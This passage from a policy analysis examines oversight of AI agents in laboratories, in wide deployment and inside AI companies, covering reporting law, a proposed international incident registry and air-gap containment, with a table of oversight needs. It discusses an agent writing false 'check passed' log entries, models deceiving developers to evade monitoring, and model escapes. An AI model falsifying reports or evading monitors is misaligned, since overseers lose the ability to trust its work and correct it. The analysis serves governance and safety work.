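Testing the model alone would reveal none of this. All four could make the false log harder to catch, especially the last, because "check passed" is an explanation that discourages the reviewer from looking.

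The study describes how companies say they work, not what their staff do in practice. The researchers did not rank the dangers because they had no data on how often each occurs. They dropped two of their initial scenarios, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic. The analysis of daily work assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

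Its main recommendation is that companies regularly measure how long they take to act on an alert, how many exceptions they have granted and how much AI-written code each reviewer has to read. They would publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker. A national laboratory could collect much the same figures about its own agents.

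### Where the law stops

Much of the law on advanced AI takes effect when a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California and European Union law, covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* goes further and requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach that level in hacking.

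California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act does cover some of what happens inside the company. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and must report certain serious incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model skipping a check on a bank account would probably not qualify. The insurer has no duties under this law because it did not develop the model.

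The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A laboratory's specialized model for predicting new materials could therefore fall outside the act, but the supplier of a general commercial model still has duties under it, even if the customer is a laboratory.

In the United States, the larger gap in oversight is at laboratories without federal funding. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that systems may be entirely outside federal oversight when a private scientist combines federal AI models or data with independent laboratory work, or when a company builds its own platform that joins AI and robots. Rules attached to grants don't cover such systems, but other federal laws still apply. Any laboratory that keeps certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, whoever pays for the work. Private employers must also follow workplace safety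 rules and report deaths and hospital admissions from accidents at work.

If fumes from the furnace with the broken fan put an employee in the hospital, a private laboratory would normally have to tell the federal workplace safety agency. If a technician found the false log entries before anyone got hurt, the laboratory could correct them and tell no one, and other laboratories using the same model would not learn of the failure. A narrow duty to report failed safeguards, in confidence if necessary, would close more of this gap than a general law on automated laboratories.

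### The call for an international body

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body that would set containment measures for AI models and keep a registry of significant security incidents. As a first step, they wanted developers to put strong barriers around models capable of hacking, including disconnecting them from the internet (an air gap). Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, connects the letter to the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. A month earlier, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed President Trump's "Accord on Super Intelligence", which committed them to some safer practices.

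The registry seems the easiest part to defend. Developers learned about some escapes months after they happened, and several incidents occurred in tests built by the same contractor. A shared record could help one company search for a failure that another had already found. But it could also make the companies that search most thoroughly look the worst, since those that never search would have little to report. The registry would need to record how thoroughly each company had searched.

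The air gap is more contentious. Many useful agents have to work on the internet, and a company that tests them only offline learns little about how they will behave there. OpenAI already trains its most advanced models offline, so an air gap is evidently practical during training. Landymore summarizes the demand as keeping systems disconnected until developers have proved them safe. METR's review of Anthropic indicates that nobody can currently provide that proof. Applied strictly, this standard would keep capable models offline indefinitely. A workable version would have to specify how much evidence of safety is enough.

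Containment also doesn't help with a downloadable model already on thousands of computers, or with the insurer's payments, where the faulty model is doing its normal job with permission. An international body would need governments to admit inspectors to companies and perhaps to secret laboratories. China and the United States would both have to agree, or the rules would burden only developers elsewhere while the two leading countries carried on. Even acting alone, the US government missed its own deadline for replacing its rules on synthetic DNA by 15 months. A registry limited to willing countries could start much sooner than a body with the power to order a halt.

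### What each arrangement needs

The table lists what must be in place for someone to catch and stop a fault like the false log. It lists AI developers separately because their internal use of AI fits neither of the other two arrangements.

| Need | Central science program | Wide deployment | Inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who can notice | Sensors that the agent cannot edit; staff who know the equipment | Customer complaints that reach the developer; checks against bank or patient records | Monitors that cover all use; reviewers who read the code before the explanation |
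| A duty to tell others | Reports of failed AI safeguards, including near misses, to every site with the same model | Reports from customers to the developer, and from the developer to other customers | Prompt reports of internal incidents to a regulator and to affected outsiders |
| Authority to halt | One named official for all sites, and any technician for a single machine | The customer for its own agent; the developer for the whole version | A named person on duty, with a deadline for acting on alerts |
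| Control of what keeps running | A safe shutdown for each machine; removal of false results from shared data | A manual fallback for urgent work; a way to warn owners of downloaded copies | A search for programs the agent started and code it changed |
| Permission to restart or expand | Approval by people who know the hazard | A return to full review after each major update | A safety review that an outsider can examine |
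| Main legal gap | Unclear authority over contractors; laboratories without federal funding | Few duties for ordinary business uses | Rules that apply mainly after release |
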